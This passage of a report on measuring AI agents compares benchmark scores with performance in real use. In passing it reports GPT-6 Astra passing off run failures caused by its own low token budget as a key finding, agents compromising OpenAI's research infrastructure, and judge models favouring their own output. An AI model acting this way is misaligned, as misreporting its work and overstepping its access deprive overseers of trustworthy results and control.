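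Salunkhe and colleagues graded all their runs this way. A judging model read the logs and saved outputs and recalculated results where necessary, without repeating the experiments. Its verdicts on whether an agent had reproduced a paper agreed fairly well with those of human graders (F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Traces also let researchers check for cheating later. NIST warns that reading only a few traces may miss rare cases, and suggests using AI tools to search more of them. It encourages evaluators to include in their reports how they reviewed the traces. With full token counts, researchers can recalculate a system's cost after prices change.

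A trace can sometimes show how a system would have done with a smaller budget. If a run solved the task at step 28, a limit of 30 steps would not have stopped it. This reasoning fails if the agents knew their limit, because they might have worked differently with a lower one. A trace cannot show what a failed run would have achieved with a larger budget.

Old traces cannot replace new runs when the model, a prompt or a message route changes, because each change can lead the agents to take different actions. Saved tool results, similarly, can be reused only for requests that an earlier agent made. If a new agent follows a link that no earlier agent opened, there is no saved web page to return.

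A trace that looks complete may still omit something that affected the run. Ollama added its extra marker after receiving the prompt, so a harness that saved only the prompt it sent would have no record of the marker. Where the inference software allows it, saving the exact tokens that reach the model would reveal such additions.

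## Benchmark scores compared with performance in real use

Even if other laboratories can reproduce a benchmark score exactly, the score may not predict how well the system will work for a customer. Researchers therefore test predictive validity, the form of criterion validity that concerns whether scores forecast results in real use.

A benchmark can rank systems correctly and still mislead people about how well those systems will perform in real use. If every system scores 20 points lower in real use than on the benchmark, a buyer who picks the top scorer gets the best system but expects it to perform better than it will.

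Researchers collect outside results in four main ways, and each has a different weakness.

| Design | What researchers observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grading | The quality of agents' work on tasks from a real job | Few tasks, and nobody depends on the result |
| Usage records | What people asked agents to do and how the sessions ended | People choose which tasks to hand over |
| Field experiments | Outcomes when chance decides which system gets a task | Slow and expensive |
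| Surveys | What people report about their own use | People may misjudge how much agents help |

Noise in either measurement makes predictive validity look lower than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the benchmark × reliability of the outside measure)

Suppose the true correlation between benchmark scores and performance in real use is 0.9. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.8 and the measure of real-world performance has a reliability of 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.57. A weak observed correlation can therefore come from a poor benchmark or from too few observations of real work.

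### New tasks of the same kind

A benchmark that predicts performance in real work should at least predict scores on new tasks of the same kind. GDPval is a public benchmark of office work in 44 occupations. Mercor, which supplies expert-made data to AI developers, extended GDPval and published scores on both versions.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
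| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

Harder tasks could explain why every model scored lower, but Fable 5's score fell much less than the others', moving it from last place to first. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2, though this figure is fragile because there are only five models and four scored within 1.5 points of each other on the public tasks. The ranking may have changed because developers tuned some models to the public tasks, or because Mercor's tasks test different skills. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that new tasks are needed.

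### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

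The score is the share of rubric items the work met, and the rubric lists what Epoch would expect from an employee. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65%, but GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the successors to the earlier models. The two newer models roughly tied on the index, but when graded by hand on Epoch's tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

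The 17-point gap is uncertain because it is based on so few tasks. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 11 tasks has a 95% interval of about ±17 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to about 34 points.

An overall index can also hide differences that matter for a particular job. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, on Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering.

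Other tests of professional work can favour a different model. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but call it bad at software engineering. They built the benchmark themselves and deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. A buyer therefore has to check which test contains work like their own.

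The mistakes models made in Epoch's tests are as informative as the scores. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A grader that checked only for a completed experiment and a written report would have passed this work.

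Epoch's choice of tasks affects its results too. Epoch dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, it is less surprising that no model meets the standard on the remaining tasks. Adding one fully solved task to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to 68%.

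### Partial credit and finished work

Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work that its 65% figure is based on if an employee had submitted it. Readers can easily mistake that figure for the share of tasks that AI can do.

Other tests assess finished work. An MIT study graded AI work from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning that it was useful without edits (Fortune, 2026). The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects and has human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). AA-Briefcase simulates office projects that last several weeks and supplies thousands of emails, chat messages and data files (The Decoder, *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*).

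| Test | Tasks | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, October 2026 | 11 from Epoch's own work | Rubric items met | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
| MIT study | Many types of work | Tasks that need no edits | About 65% (models of late 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Projects at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 office projects | Tasks that meet every criterion | 3% (Fable 5) |

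Fable 5 met the highest share of criteria on AA-Briefcase, but it met all of a task's criteria on only 3% of tasks. Agents in Yu and colleagues' simulated company also did better on subtasks than on whole tasks, though the gap was smaller.

The completion rate also depends on the quality required. In the MIT study, the model's chance of scoring a 9 ("superior" quality) never exceeded 50%, however much time it had.

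The best result on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety paired the newer models with stronger harnesses, so the rise doesn't show how much the models alone improved. Epoch AI considers this benchmark more realistic than GDPval because its tasks come from real projects, while experts devised GDPval's. But the benchmark doesn't let agents ask questions or revise their work after feedback, as they could with a real client.

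### Usage records from Anthropic

Usage records cover far more work than experts could grade. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with Claude Code, the company's own product.

A model read each transcript and judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A stricter measure, verified success, also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching code commit or the user's explicit confirmation. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and at least partial success 89% of the time, so a company could quote either figure for the same sessions.

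Neither figure shows whether anyone went on to use the code, because Anthropic cannot observe that. Anthropic did compare some of the model's labels with automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This is good evidence that the model recognises the type of work, but little evidence of whether the work succeeded.

Results also varied with the user's expertise. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, estimated value and month, so differences in those don't explain the gap. However, the expertise ratings came from the same transcripts as the success ratings, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly for other reasons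 could have made its user look less expert.

During the study, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. A benchmark of only bug repairs would therefore have represented less of Claude Code's use in April than in October, even if its tasks had no flaws.

### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

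OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examines how the company's research staff use its coding agents. It estimates that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates by task length. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

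These are a company's estimates for its own product. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose a classifier judges 40 of 100 tasks successful, 40 failed and 20 uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

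People also decide which tasks to give an agent, and their choices change as they come to trust it. In a hypothetical case, an agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If 90% of its tasks are easy, its overall success rate is 75%. A new version succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, so people give it equal numbers of each. The overall success rate falls to 62.5%, even though the new version is better at both kinds of task. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

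The agents' working conditions also changed during the year. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training containers, then restored it with tighter restrictions. A difference in success rates before and after that date could be due to the new restrictions as well as any change in the agents.

According to the September report, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Epoch's tests allowed no intervention, so they may understate what the same models can do with some supervision.

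### Why capable agents are harder to measure

OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from the company's employees than on METR's original test tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The METR tasks were easier, and software could check more of the answers.

METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Measuring how long people need for such tasks is expensive. Having three people each attempt 50 tasks of 27 hours would take 4,050 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. METR's update therefore includes tasks whose length it estimated rather than measured.

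Other tasks have no answer that a program can check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 came much closer to METR's standard than models from a year earlier. This kind of grading takes experts' time, and experts may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

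Evidence from inside companies could fill some of the gap, but outsiders often can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential evidence about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR listed what it had to leave out, so readers know what is missing but can't test the conclusions themselves.

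### Multi-agent systems in use

Records from deployed systems provide even less evidence about whether teams of agents do better than single agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, and more researchers were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI's count includes both the agents that researchers started and the subagents that those agents launched. Because agents running in separate sessions are not a team, the count cannot show how common multi-agent systems are.

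OpenAI did not compare teams of agents with single agents on the same tasks and budget, so higher success rates could come from better models, more computation, better instructions or teamwork. By November the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports use of up to $23,000 a day.

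Anthropic's study has one category for sessions whose main purpose was to direct other agents or automated pipelines. That category and testing together made up 5% of sessions. The study left out sessions with no person involved, which are a substantial share of use and may include many automated teams. It also did not compare multi-agent systems with single agents.

Developers' own accounts are more useful for finding problems than for measuring how much teamwork helps. Shu and colleagues, for example, measured waiting time and found a drawback of their agent team that its success rate did not include.

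A field experiment could measure the benefit. Suppose a company assigns each incoming task at random to the invented team of three agents or to the single agent, with the same budget for both. Users no longer choose which system gets which task, and any software update affects both groups. But each task goes to only one system, so the company cannot compare results task by task. If the true success rates are 62% and 58%, it would need about

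(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.04² = 2,348

tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The company could halve that number by running both systems on every task and sending only one result to the customer. Experts would grade both results without knowing which system produced each one. With the task-by-task disagreement assumed earlier, about 1,200 tasks would be enough. This method is unsuitable for tasks such as issuing refunds, unless one of the systems can work in a realistic copy of the environment.

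### Choosing tasks and checking graders

Benchmark developers can use usage records to decide how much weight to give each type of task. The mix of tasks affects success rates as well as token costs. Based on OpenAI's figures, agents would succeed about 68% of the time for a group whose tasks are 80% monitoring training runs and 20% serving code, and about 36% of the time for a group with the opposite mix.

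Records of agent use leave out the work that people never give to agents. To include that work, developers can ask staff to list everything they did in a typical week, then sample tasks from the list. Before its 2026 tests, Epoch AI proposed a similar approach of choosing tasks that people do regularly and continuing to check how well AI does them. Tasks that models have already mastered should stay in a separate set so that developers notice if a later version fails them.

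Real users can also check the grader. For code, the best judges are often a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Code can pass every test and still solve the wrong problem or be hard to maintain. Suppose maintainers review the hypothetical team's 62 passing solutions and accept 45, then accept 48 of the single agent's 58. The team led by four on the tests but trails by three after review, so the grader had favoured the team. Reducing both scores equally would have left the team ahead.

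The reviewers should not know which system wrote each solution. The sample should include failures, as in any audit, and also solutions written by people. If maintainers reject a fifth of the solutions written by people, their rejection of 17 of the team's 62 looks less serious.

Models used as judges need the same check. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a judge built on the same model as the agents could score those agents too highly. Blind comparisons with human work would reveal this bias.

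Failures in use can become new benchmark tasks. For example, GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment could become a task in which an agent receives results with 22% of the answers missing. The grader would check whether the agent finds the low token budget before it draws conclusions about the models.
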